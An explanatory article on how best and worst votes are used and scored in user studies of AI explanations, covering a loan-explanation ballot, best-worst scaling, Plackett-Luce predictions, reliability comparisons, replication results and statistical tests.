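# Best and worst votes in user studies of AI explanations: what they show about understandability

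## What a best or worst vote asks, and what it is meant to measure

Explainable AI (XAI) is the part of machine learning research that tries to make model outputs understandable to people. A model that sorts loan applications may combine its inputs in ways that nobody can follow from the numbers, so researchers attach an explanation, such as a sentence, a chart, or a list of the inputs that counted most. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines the goal, interpretability, as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. There are many methods for producing explanations. One common way to choose between them is to show people several explanations and ask which is best, and sometimes also which is worst.

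Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, built such a ballot around a customer they call Evan. He wants to borrow $12,500 over 60 months at 17.5% interest. He has a credit rating of E on a scale from A to F, five years in employment and a salary of $30,000. A statistical model trained on past loans turns him down because of his income. The participant plays the loan officer who has to tell him, and sees three explanations:

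- Evan's income needs to be higher than $42,000, and if it had been, he could have had the loan.
- His income needs to be higher than $42,000, and he could get there through a promotion, a second job or a new job.
- His income needs to be higher than $42,000, and he should find approaches to increase it.

The participant ranks them from most to least suitable. First place amounts to a best vote and last place to a worst vote.

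Each of the three texts is an explanation variant, one of several versions of an explanation for the same model output. Variants can differ in method, content or format. Evan's variants differ only in content, and Singh and colleagues padded the first one so that participants would not choose by length. Some studies only partly fit this definition. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two explanations of the same case, but the explanations came from two separately trained models that used different input features, so people were comparing the models as well as the texts.

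### What the participant can answer

Studies collect votes in four main formats. They differ in how many of the possible pairs of variants a single answer puts in order.

| Format | What the participant does | Pairs settled, 3 variants | Pairs settled, 4 variants | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best | Marks one variant | 2 of 3 | 3 of 6 | The order of all the others |
| Pairwise comparison | Chooses between two variants shown together | 1 of 3 per question | 1 of 6 per question | Every pair not yet shown |
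| Best and worst | Marks one of each | 3 of 3 | 5 of 6 | The order of the middle |
| Full ranking | Puts all variants in order | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 | Nothing about order |

The table's figures follow from the number of pairs in a set of n variants, which is n(n−1)/2. The best vote orders n−1 of them, because it places the winner above every other variant. The worst vote places the loser below every other variant, but it adds only n−2 pairs because the best vote already orders the winner and the loser. With two variants, the worst vote adds nothing. With three, it adds the one missing pair, so the two votes give the full ranking, and Evan's ballot would lose no information if participants marked only the best and worst. With four variants, one pair in the middle stays unordered, and with six variants, six pairs do.

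In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) argue for showing four items at a time because two questions, which is best and which is worst, settle five of the six comparisons between pairs. Asking about every pair separately takes a number of questions that grows with the square of the number of items. They were collecting judgements of how positive or negative words are, not votes on explanations.

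A question can also force a choice between the explanations or allow answers such as "equal" or "neither". In *HiBRIDGE* (2026), a study of explanations for a robot that talks to groups, participants saw two explanations side by side and could also answer "both" or "neither". Twenty people judged four video clips each, and one explanation type won 45 of the 80 judgements. The other 35 were votes for the other type, "both" or "neither". A forced choice would have made undecided participants pick one explanation, and readers could not have told those votes from firm preferences.

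All four formats record how explanations compare, not how good each one is, so the best vote can go to an obscure explanation and the worst vote to a clear one. A rating scale, which asks for a score for one explanation, is meant to measure how good it is. A ballot can provide some of this information if it includes an option with a known meaning. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 people ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one (what would have had to be different) and no explanation for six confusing scenes in an automated home. If a voter ranks an explanation below "no explanation", that voter considers it worse than none, which an ordinary last place can't show.

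The opposite design compares the new method with a weak alternative. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, complain that many of the evaluations they read asked people to choose between the new method and a plainly worse baseline, for instance one with grammatical errors. A large majority is easy to get in such a vote, so readers learn little from it about the winning method.

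The wording of the question matters at least as much as the format. Singh and colleagues asked which explanation was "most suitable to present to the customer". In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), which also used loan scenarios, people picked the most useful one. Doshi-Velez and Kim refer to "higher quality" in their general description of the pairwise version. Rossberg and colleagues asked which explanation people understood better, the only one of these four questions to mention understanding. The same person could reasonably answer the four differently. Some of Evan's loan officers disliked the advice about finding a better job because it sounded condescending, and people can dislike advice for that reason even when they understand it.

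### Who sees which variants

A best or worst vote only works if the voter sees more than one variant, so it needs a within-subjects design, in which each participant goes through all the conditions. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one condition, and the researcher compares groups. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that slightly more than 55% used between-subjects designs, around 30% within-subjects and about 15% mixed.

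Within-subjects studies need fewer people, which helps when the participants are specialists such as radiologists. But what a participant sees first can affect how they judge what comes next. Singh and colleagues randomised the order of the three explanations for this reason, and Rossberg and colleagues also balanced it across participants.

Even with randomising, voters still compare the versions, whereas Evan will get one letter and never see the two the bank did not send. A difference that is obvious side by side may not matter to someone who reads only one version. A between-subjects study, in which each participant sees only one version, is closer to his position, but it cannot produce best or worst votes. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), on systems that recommend things to groups, randomly assigned each participant to a text explanation, a graph or no explanation,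 and then measured understanding in each group.

### What a vote might be measuring

Understandability is how well a person can grasp an explanation and use it to understand the model. A person can understand a sentence about an applicant's income of $42,000 and still have little idea how the model treats other applicants. Rong and colleagues therefore distinguish between understanding an explanation and understanding the model.

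They also distinguish perceived understandability from tested understandability. People report the first, typically by agreeing with a statement such as "I understand this decision algorithm", while a task measures the second by what people can do. Rong and colleagues warn that the two often differ.

A prominent task measures simulatability, which is how well a person given an explanation can predict what the model will do. In forward simulation, the participant sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant predicts the output for a changed input, such as whether the model would approve Evan on a salary of $45,000. That question would be a poor test because all three explanations state the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, identify the same flaw in earlier forward tests, so they test people on different cases from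 the ones explained. They also measure how well people predict before seeing any explanations, because people gain some of the skill from the examples alone.

Asking participants to predict the bank's decisions for new applicants would test Evan's explanations more strictly than asking them to vote. The $42,000 figure came from varying only his income, so it may not hold for an applicant with a better credit rating or a smaller loan. A participant who takes it for the bank's general rule may predict badly, even if the explanation seemed clear. All three variants contain the same figure and differ only in their advice, so there is no obvious reason why one should produce better predictions than another, even if one gets far more votes.

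*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of two further properties. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses both terms and follows Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Satisfaction is how content a person is with the explanation, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire.

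*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) uses a thought experiment to show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In Evan's case, suppose the bank replaces its model with one that ignores income and rejects him for his credit rating, but keeps sending the old text. The text is as plausible as before, so voters would have no reason to change their votes, and they would report the same satisfaction and sense of understanding. But the explanation is no longer faithful. Anyone who uses it to predict the new model's decision on an applicant who earns $50,000 and has an E rating will be wrong.

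Jacovi and Goldberg draw a strict rule from cases of this kind, which is that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model, because if they understood the model well enough to check, they would not need the explanation. Their judgements measure plausibility instead. This seems right for votes. Voters see the texts but not the computation, so their votes are not evidence of faithfulness. Voters are also not asked to make a prediction, so the vote does not measure simulatability either. It measures at most perceived understandability, and only if voters are asked about it. Otherwise it measures an overall preference that mixes clarity, tone, usefulness and plausibility in unknown proportions.

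It also matters who votes. Schuff and colleagues argue that the quality of an explanation exists only relative to a group of users, with their own goals and background knowledge. In Evan's case, the voters were crowdworkers who played loan officers and guessed what would suit a customer, so their votes don't directly show what a customer like Evan would prefer.

### Why researchers use votes anyway

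Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of explanations into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people on real tasks: practising loan officers, say, who use the explanations to catch the model's mistakes.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps real people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can do it.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. It computes a stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation mentions.

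Votes belong to the human-grounded level of evaluation. Doshi-Velez and Kim list the forced choice between two explanations there, alongside forward and counterfactual simulation, and describe it as a "basic face-validity test made quantitative". Face validity means that something looks right on inspection, so by this description the votes only show how many people think an explanation looks good.

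At the higher level, real tasks measure whether explanations help users, which is often what matters, but not whether the explanations are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

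Votes are attractive largely for practical reasons. Singh and colleagues paid $9 an hour, and participants took 31 minutes on average to rank the explanations in fifteen scenarios and write down their reasons, which comes to about 31 cents a ranking. Hase and Bansal's simulation tests required trained undergraduates who first took a screening test, worked in person and were paid $15 an hour. In the forward version, each student studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output on new cases, reviewed the same examples with explanations, and predicted again.

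A vote also needs no correct answer. To mark a simulation test, the researcher has to run the model on every item and balance the items so that people cannot score well by guessing the true label instead of the model's output. For a vote, the researcher only has to write the variants and count the votes. However, the researcher cannot tell from the count whether someone misread all three texts or clicked at random. Singh and colleagues had to use the written reasons to identify such voters, and kept 54 of their 70 participants.

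Votes look even better compared with the usual alternative, which is not to ask users at all. Suh and colleagues searched a large literature database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which only 128, or 0.7%, tested their explanations with people. That figure is probably too low, because the search matched particular phrases in titles and abstracts and would miss user studies described in other words. An earlier survey of 300 papers, which they cite, found that one in five evaluated with users. Even by that count, most methods are published without anyone outside the project judging the explanations.

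### From "best" to "easier to understand"

Problems start when researchers infer from many best votes that an explanation is easier to understand, or from many worst votes that it is hard to understand. Rossberg and colleagues make one of the more careful versions of this inference. They asked about understanding directly, and they conclude from the votes that their method can produce more understandable explanations. They also say that future work may wish to measure objective comprehension, since their data were subjective.

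Winning a best vote shows that an explanation is understandable only if three conditions hold. Voters must have judged clarity rather than tone or usefulness. The clarity they felt must match something they could do with the explanation, such as predicting the model's next decision. The rival variants must also have been good enough for a win to be meaningful. Careful wording can help with the first condition, and a fair choice of variants can help with the third. Whether people perform better with explanations that feel clearer is an empirical question that collecting more votes cannot settle.

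## How votes are turned into scores

Researchers turn the votes into a score for each variant, then decide whether the scores differ by more than chance would explain. The methods come mostly from marketing research and mathematical psychology. People used them to study products and words long before applying them to explanations, and some of the findings about words do not carry over to explanations.

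### Where best-worst scaling comes from

In best-worst scaling, researchers ask people to pick the best and worst items in a small set and compute scores from the answers. Jordan Louviere, who studies consumer choice, developed it in 1987 at the University of Alberta. He was curious what researchers could do with data on more than people's top choice, according to *Introduction and overview of the book*, the opening chapter of his textbook with Terry Flynn and Anthony Marley.

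The theory behind best-worst scaling dates back to 1959, when the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that every option has a weight and that people choose an option with a probability proportional to its weight. Marley worked on related models in the 1960s, in papers such as *Some probabilistic models of simple choice and ranking* (1968). His later work with Flynn and Louviere, *Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice* (2008), gave a mathematical treatment that includes choices among the attributes of an object. Studies of explanations use the simplest version, in which people choose among whole objects. Louviere, Lings and colleagues (2013) call this version Case 1 in *An Introduction to the Application of (Case 1) Best-Worst Scaling in Marketing*.

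Marley points out in *Best-worst scaling* that the name can refer to a way of collecting data, a theory of how people choose their best and worst items, or both. Researchers can count best and worst votes without accepting Luce's weights, but they need the theory to predict how many worst votes a variant with a given share of best votes will get.

### The best-minus-worst score

Voting for the best and worst of four variants ranks five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017) used this kind of vote in *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* to measure the strength of emotion in tweets.

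The usual score needs only counting. Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024), in *You are an expert annotator*, write it as:

score = (best votes − worst votes) / number of times shown

A variant's score is its best votes minus its worst votes, divided by the number of ballots it appeared on. A variant that appeared on 40 ballots and received 18 best votes and 6 worst votes scores (18 − 6)/40 = 0.30. Scores range from −1, if every voter picked the variant as worst, to +1, if every voter picked it as best. Some authors multiply the score by 100. Kiritchenko and Mohammad used the same method for their word ratings, and cite Louviere's textbook for the finding that its results are similar to those of more sophisticated statistical models.

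With three variants, first place counts as +1, second as 0 and third as −1, so the score equals 2 minus the average rank. With two variants, the score is the share of wins minus the share of losses.

A score of zero can mean that nobody picked the variant as best or worst, or that half the voters picked it as best and the other half as worst. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the score alone, so researchers should also report the numbers of best and worst votes.

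### What the worst votes should look like

The Plackett-Luce model extends Luce's rule from one choice to a whole ranking. In the model, a person chooses an item as best with probability proportional to its weight, then chooses the next best from the remaining items in the same way, and continues until only one item is left, which is ranked last.

Take three variants with weights of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. The weights add up to 1, so they are also the chances of a best vote. For C to come last, A and B have to take the first two places, which can happen in two ways:

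- A first, then B: 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.300
- B first, then A: 0.3 × 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.214

Together that gives C a 0.514 chance of last place. The same steps for the other two variants give this table:

| Variant | Chance of a best vote | Chance of a worst vote | Expected best-minus-worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.161 | +0.339 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.325 | −0.025 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.514 | −0.314 |

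The chances of coming last are about 0.16 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.51 for C. C gets two fifths as many best votes as A, but more than three times as many worst votes.

A shorter calculation also gives 0.514. C comes last exactly when it beats neither A nor B, so the probability is 1 minus the chance that C beats A (0.2/0.7), minus the chance that C beats B (0.2/0.5), plus the chance that it beats both (0.2). The last term is added back because the two subtractions removed that case twice. Mathematicians call this inclusion-exclusion, and it works for larger sets too. *Best, worst, and Best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models* proposes a family of best-worst models based on such an identity.

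Under Plackett-Luce, the best votes are enough to estimate the weights, and the weights determine how many worst votes to expect. If the model is right, counting the worst votes only makes the estimates more precise. If it is wrong, the worst votes can show where it fails. For example, if B gets 30 of 100 best votes and 55 worst votes, when the model predicts about 33 worst votes, B probably divides people in a way that a single weight can't describe.

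The model also assumes that people build their ranking from the top. Software for best-worst data often uses a variant in which people pick the best item with probability proportional to its weight, then pick the worst of the rest with probability proportional to one divided by its weight. For three items, the two models give the same numbers, because only two items remain after the best vote and rejecting one is the same as preferring the other. For four or more, the numbers differ. If people pick the worst item first, using the same inverse weights, the chances change even for three items, to about 0.19, 0.32 and 0.48. This change is small enough that detecting it would take a large study.

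### When two variants are nearly the same

Under Luce's rule, the odds of voters choosing A over B are 5 to 3 whether or not C is an option. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it means that adding or removing an option does not change the odds between the others. It simplifies the mathematics, but it often fails when two of the variants are nearly identical.

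Evan's ballot is a good candidate for such a failure. One of his explanations only gives the income he would have needed, while the other two add advice on earning more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people first compare the plain text with one of the advice texts, and 60 prefer the advice. Then the second advice text is added, and voters find it about as good as the first. If the odds between the plain text and each advice text stayed at 40 to 60, the plain text would get 25 best votes and each advice text 37 or 38. But the 40 people who dislike advice have no reason to switch to another text with advice in it, so the more likely result is 40 best votes for the plain text and 30 for each advice text. The plain text then wins through vote splitting, because the 60 voters who prefer either advice text to it divide their votes between the two.

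In this example, counting worst votes makes the scores match what the majority wants. The 60 people who want advice all put the plain text last, and the other 40 split their worst votes evenly between the two advice texts. The plain text scores (40 − 60)/100 = −0.20, and each advice text scores (30 − 20)/100 = +0.10.

Worst votes don't always help, though. Suppose instead that everyone finds the first advice text a little better than the second, and that 55 of 100 people prefer the plain text to both, while the other 45 put it last. The plain text gets 55 best and 45 worst votes, for a score of +0.10. The first advice text gets 45 best votes and no worst votes, for a score of +0.45, because the 55 people who prefer the plain text all give their worst votes to the second advice text. Without the second advice text, the first would have lost to the plain text by 45 to 55.

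Researchers can easily produce this situation by accident. Studies often include a stripped-down version of the new method among the options to find out which of its parts matter. People who dislike the method will tend to vote that version worst, so the full version receives fewer worst votes and a higher score.

### Which variant wins

Even without near-copies, the winner can depend on the counting rule. Here is an invented vote by 100 people on three formats of one explanation:

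| Variant | Best votes | Worst votes | Best-minus-worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | 42 | 50 | −0.08 |
| Sentence | 40 | 28 | +0.12 |
| Feature list | 18 | 22 | −0.04 |

The chart has the most "best" votes, the feature list has the fewest "worst" votes, and the sentence has the highest score when "worst" votes are subtracted from "best" votes. A paper could truthfully report any of the three as the preferred format.

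The choice of rule should depend on how the explanations will be used. If users can pick their own format, a lot of best votes is a good reason to offer the chart, since people who hate it can ignore it. If a bank has to send everyone the same letter, it may care more about worst votes, because half of its customers would get the format they like least. But few worst votes may also mean only that a variant is inoffensive. By convention, the best-minus-worst score lets one best vote cancel one worst vote, but someone who worries mostly about confusing people might count worst votes double. Researchers should choose the rule before they look at the votes, because with three rules and close totals there is a fair chance that one of them favours the new method.

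### Are votes more reliable than ratings?

People usually cite Kiritchenko and Mohammad's comparison with rating scales as evidence for best-worst scaling. They had crowdworkers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English terms were, about half of them single words and half short phrases such as "would be very easy". In the rating condition, twenty people scored each term from −4 to 4. In the voting condition, people saw four terms at a time and marked the most positive and the most negative. Each term appeared in eight of the 6,414 sets, and ten people judged each set. Both methods therefore produced the same number of annotations, just over 64,000.

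To measure reliability, they randomly split the annotations into two halves, computed scores from each half, correlated the two sets of scores, and averaged the result over 100 splits. This split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, a difference that is statistically significant but not large. The difference was much larger for difficult items. For positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings, although there were only 83 of these phrases. When the same worker rated the same term twice on the rating scale, the two ratings differed 37% of the time.

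Best-worst scaling also needed only 30% as many annotations as ratings did to reach 0.95, but it may not have saved time. Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted each ballot as one annotation, the same as one rating, even though a voter has to read four terms and give two answers. They acknowledge that the mental effort differs but don't measure it. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from another annotation task that best-worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long as assigning categories. If that ratio applied here, 30% of the annotations would take about 1.35 times as long as the full set of ratings.

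Han and colleagues found evidence in favour of ratings. They used repeated rounds of best-worst voting to sort product reviews from negative to positive, then checked which cheaper method came closest to that order. A simple slider did, and they conclude that researchers can comfortably use it instead. Because the votes were the benchmark, the comparison could not show whether the slider was more accurate. But the slider scores also correlated at 0.88 with the original reviewers' star ratings, so they reflected more than agreement with the votes.

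Other results are mixed. *Best-Worst Scaling Improves Measurement of First Impressions* (Burton, Burton and colleagues, 2019) found that votes on faces, averaged over a group, correlated almost perfectly with ratings. *How reproducible is best-worst scaling for human evaluation?* (van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues, 2023) discusses two studies of dialogue systems that found best-worst scaling less reliable than magnitude estimation, in which people give numbers relative to a reference item. The advantage of votes probably depends on the material and may be small when a study collects many answers per item.

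### Why a reliability of 0.98 doesn't carry over to explanations

Scores are reliable if another group of similar people would produce similar ones, and valid if they measure what the researcher wants to measure. If everyone votes for the politest explanation, the split-half reliability will be excellent, but the scores will not measure understandability. This is a minor worry for the sentiment of a word, because how positive a word sounds to people is more or less what the researcher wants to know. Understandability also includes what people can do with an explanation, which the votes do not measure.

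In *When is best-worst best?*, Hollis and Westbury (2018) directly checked the validity of word scores by testing how well scores from different response formats predicted other data. They found that best-worst scaling usually did better than the alternatives, with less data. The comparison did not include explanations.

The number of items also affects how likely two groups are to agree by chance. A correlation across 3,207 terms is unlikely to arise by chance, but two groups voting at random on three explanation methods have a one in six chance of producing the same order. Each term was also compared with many different terms across its eight sets, whereas each of the three methods is compared with the same two on every ballot, so any peculiarity of that set affects every vote.

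Disagreement among voters also means different things when scoring words and when comparing explanation methods. In *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2016), a companion paper on the same ballots, 80% of answers matched the most common answer. *Word Affect Intensities* (2017) explains why the other 20% did no harm. If two words are about equally intense, people should disagree about which is higher, and their disagreement correctly gives the words similar scores. The paper therefore rejects ordinary agreement statistics as a quality check and uses split-half reliability instead. A study of three explanation methods, however, is meant to find out whether one is better than the others. If voters disagree a lot, the methods may be about equally good, people may have different tastes, or many of them may have clicked at random.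 Readers can't tell which from the score alone, so agreement is worth reporting too in studies of explanations.

Reliability also falls when the material is harder to judge. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez had three people judge each set of four tweets and found split-half reliabilities of roughly 0.78 to 0.88, depending on the emotion. Explanations of a model's output are longer than most tweets, and what counts as "best" is less clear.

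### What happened when others repeated the votes

Two teams independently repeated the same published vote on computer-written text and got opposite results. The original study, by Puduppully and Lapata in 2021, compared summaries of basketball games written by four programs and by people. Crowdworkers saw two summaries at a time and chose the better one for grammar, coherence or avoiding repetition. A simple program that fills in templates came last on all three, with scores from −37 to −62 on the scale from −100 to 100.

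Van Miltenburg and colleagues collected 1,800 new judgements with the original materials, and the template program came first on all three criteria. The rank correlations with the original scores were −0.21, −0.10 and −0.05, each based on only five sources of text. Arvan and Parde (2023), in *Human Evaluation Reproduction Report for Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning*, also collected 1,800 judgements, but the template program came last, as it had in the original study. Their scores correlated at 0.90 with the original ones. But the gaps between scores were much smaller (the template program's grammar score went from −62 to −23), and agreement between voters was about zero, compared with 0.47 in the original study, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Random clicking would pull all the scores towards zero while leaving some of the original order intact.

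It isn't clear why the two teams got such different results. Both studies were small, and van Miltenburg and colleagues estimate that the design had only a 64% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. The quality checks may also have contributed. Both teams barred workers from later batches if they judged a template text more coherent than a human-written one, which removes careless workers but also people who sincerely like the template texts. Arvan and Parde ran their study second and also excluded everyone the first team had barred, so their voters may have been less favourable to the template program from the start, though neither team tested this.

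These studies call their method best-worst scaling, but each ballot has only two texts, so the worst vote adds no information beyond the best vote. The studies show how fragile crowdsourced comparisons of a few systems can be, but they provide no evidence about worst votes.

A third reproduction is closer to explainable AI. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated part of a 2020 study by Atanasova and colleagues on explanations for fact-checking verdicts. Three doctoral students each ranked three explanations for 40 claims: one written by a human fact-checker, one from a model trained jointly to explain and to judge the claim, and one from a model trained to explain separately. The average ranks were 1.58, 1.83 and 2.03, in the same order as the original's 1.48, 1.68 and 1.89. Agreement was low in both studies, at 0.35 and 0.26, and one of the three students ranked the jointly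 trained model above the human. The raters judged coverage, meaning whether the explanation contained the important points, so the result is weak evidence of how easy the explanations were to understand.

### Testing whether a difference is real

Many studies use a chi-square test, which compares the observed vote counts with the counts expected if all variants were equally popular. For example, if 60 people each cast one best vote among three variants, the expected count is 20 per variant. If the variants receive 30, 18 and 12 votes, the squared differences from 20, each divided by 20, add up to (100 + 4 + 64)/20 = 8.4. Three equally popular variants would produce a value at least this large about 1.5% of the time, so most researchers would call the difference significant.

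This calculation is valid only if the 60 votes are independent. Suppose instead that they came from ten people who each voted for one format in all six of their cases. Five people chose the first format, three the second and two the third. The totals would still be 30, 18 and 12, and the pooled test would still give 8.4. But counting each person once gives 1.4, and chance would produce a value at least that large about half of the time. Real voters are less consistent than this, so the error is usually smaller, but it goes in the same direction.

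Participants in these studies normally vote more than once. The 80 judgements in the robot study came from 20 people, and Evan's loan officers each ranked explanations for fifteen scenarios. On crowdsourcing platforms, the number of tasks per person can also vary widely. In the study by van Miltenburg and colleagues, one worker completed 67 tasks, while others did only one.

The Friedman test uses ranks instead of pooled counts. It takes one ranking from each person, adds up the ranks for each variant, and checks whether the sums differ more than chance would explain. If someone votes on several cases, their votes first need to be combined into one ranking, for instance by averaging over the cases. Otherwise the test has the same problem as the pooled chi-square.

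For three variants without ties, the Friedman statistic is the sum of the squared differences between each variant's best and worst votes, divided by the number of voters. In the invented vote on chart, sentence and feature list, that gives (64 + 144 + 16)/100 = 2.24, which is well within the range of chance. A chi-square test on the best votes alone gives 10.6 for the same ballots, which is highly significant. Both results are correct, because the feature list does get few best votes, but the chart's many best votes and many worst votes cancel out, so no variant has a clearly better average rank. With four variants, best and worst votes leave the middle two tied, so the Friedman test needs a correction for ties.

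Mixed-effects logistic regression can use every vote while accounting for who cast it. Logistic regression estimates how the odds of winning depend on the variant. "Mixed effects" means the model also includes random terms for the people and cases in the study. Researchers often add a random intercept for each person to allow for some people saying yes more often than others. This achieves nothing on a ballot, because everyone casts exactly one best vote. People differ in which variant they favour, so researchers need to let the effect of each variant vary from person to person.

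Van Miltenburg and colleagues ran a regression of this type with random effects for individual summaries and found no significant effect of the order in which the two texts appeared. They entered each judgement as two rows, a 1 for the winner and a 0 for the loser. The two rows contain the same information, so a model that treats them as independent counts each vote twice. A conditional logit model avoids this by treating each ballot as one choice among the variants on it. Its formula is Luce's rule.

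Best and worst votes from one ballot are not independent, since nobody can pick the same variant as both. Even if people vote at random on three variants, a variant's best and worst votes have a correlation of −0.5. Testing the best votes and the worst votes separately therefore does not give two independent confirmations. Putting both sets of counts into one chi-square table is also a mistake, because every voter would appear in it twice. With 60 random voters and three variants, the standard error of a best-minus-worst score is 0.105, but treating the two counts as independent gives 0.086, which is too small.

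A fairly simple way around most of these problems is to resample people rather than votes. The researcher draws 60 voters at random from the original 60, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, keeps all of each person's ballots, and recomputes the scores. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the scores, and the winner, depend on who happened to take part. The method works for any of the counting rules but needs a reasonable number of voters, and a panel of three, like the one in Loakman and Lin, is too small for it to be of much use.

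## What the worst votes add to the best votes

Suppose that 60 people see four explanation variants for one decision, and each marks the best and the worst. The numbers are invented:

| Variant | Best votes | Worst votes | Neither | Best-minus-worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 22 | 14 | +0.03 |
| B | 20 | 4 | 36 | +0.27 |
| C | 10 | 12 | 38 | −0.03 |
| D | 6 | 22 | 32 | −0.27 |

A study that asked only for the best variant would report A as the winner. B has the highest best-minus-worst score, because hardly anyone rejects it. If everyone voted at random, each variant would get about 15 votes of each kind, so 15 is a useful line to compare the counts with:

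- A is above 15 in both columns. It divides people.
- C is below 15 in both columns. Few people love it and few reject it.
- D is below 15 in best votes and above 15 in worst votes. People plainly reject it.

Researchers hope their own method will get results like B's, with many best votes and few worst votes. A and C have almost the same score, but 46 of the 60 voters chose A as either best or worst, while only 22 did so for C. C and D both look unpopular on best votes alone, but almost twice as many people voted D worst as voted C worst.

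B is the better choice even if a worst vote counts only a quarter as much as a best vote. If each worst vote cancels w best votes, A ends up with 24 − 22w and B with 20 − 4w, so B is ahead once w is greater than 2/9.

### The loan study

Singh and colleagues' loan study, the source of Evan's ballot, shows how much this can matter with real votes. They trained their model on past loans from the lender Lending Club and picked fifteen customers at random, nine of whom the model refused and six of whom it approved. For each customer they wrote three texts by hand, taking the advice from financial websites. All three texts state what would have changed the decision. The no-advice text adds nothing else, the specific-advice text adds a particular action, and the generic-advice text adds a general direction. The 54 participants ranked the texts for all fifteen customers, which gives 810 rankings.

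| Text | First places | Second places | Last places | Best-minus-worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific advice | 396 | 238 | 176 | +0.27 |
| Generic advice | 214 | 384 | 212 | 0.00 |
| No advice | 200 | 188 | 422 | −0.27 |

By the paper's counts, specific advice wins under any scoring rule. Generic advice and no advice got similar numbers of best votes, 214 and 200, but no advice got about twice as many worst votes. An even split would give each text 270 votes of each kind. Generic advice got fewer than 270 of both, so relatively few people loved or rejected it, while people clearly rejected the text without advice.

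The last places also show a more consistent difference across customers than the first places do. The no-advice option got more last places than generic advice in fourteen of the fifteen scenarios, whereas it got more first places in eight and fewer in seven.

Singh and colleagues tested the first and last places separately, using counts of how often each person put each text in each position. This avoids treating 810 rankings from 54 people as 810 independent votes, a mistake their pooled chi-square tests do make. On average, participants put the text with specific advice first in 7.3 scenarios, the one with generic advice in 4.0 and the one with no advice in 3.7. They put the text with no advice last in 7.8 scenarios, the one with generic advice in 3.9 and the one with specific advice in 3.3. The text with specific advice had a significant lead in first places, as did the text with no advice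 in last places.

The worst votes rarely changed the winner, though. In fourteen of the fifteen scenarios, the text with the most best votes also had the highest best-minus-worst score. Asking only for the best text would therefore usually have been enough to choose which one to send, but the worst votes were needed to judge whether generic advice is an acceptable substitute, which might matter if specific advice is hard to generate automatically.

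### Could the first places have predicted the last places?

The Plackett-Luce model can predict the last places from the first places alone. Singh and colleagues did not fit this model, so the predictions here are a separate calculation from their counts. With the shares of first places as weights (0.489 for specific advice, 0.264 for generic advice and 0.247 for no advice), the model predicts that specific advice comes last in about 18% of rankings, generic advice in 40% and no advice in 43%. The observed shares were 22%, 26% and 52%. The largest error is for generic advice, which came last 212 times, compared with a predicted 321.

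One more number from the paper shows where the model goes wrong. Singh and colleagues removed the generic advice from every ranking and found that specific advice would then have beaten no advice by 558 to 252. Together with the totals above, this fixes how many times each of the six possible orders occurred:

| Order, from first to last | Observed | Predicted from first places |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, generic, none | 260 | 205 |
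| Specific, none, generic | 136 | 191 |
| Generic, specific, none | 162 | 142 |
| Generic, none, specific | 52 | 72 |
| None, generic, specific | 124 | 70 |
| None, specific, generic | 76 | 130 |

The largest errors, relative to the number of votes, are in the last two rows. When people put no advice first, the model predicts that most of them will put specific advice second, because it is the most popular remaining text, but 124 of these 200 rankings have generic advice second. This makes sense if the texts lie on a line from no direction to a lot of direction, with generic advice in the middle. People at either end would then object less to generic advice than to the text at the opposite end.

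Differences between people could produce this gap even if everyone followed the model exactly. If half of the voters give specific advice, generic advice and no advice weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other half give them weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the three options get 40%, 20% and 40% of the pooled best votes. From these shares, the model predicts that generic advice comes last 53% of the time. But it comes last only 31% of the time within each half, and therefore overall.

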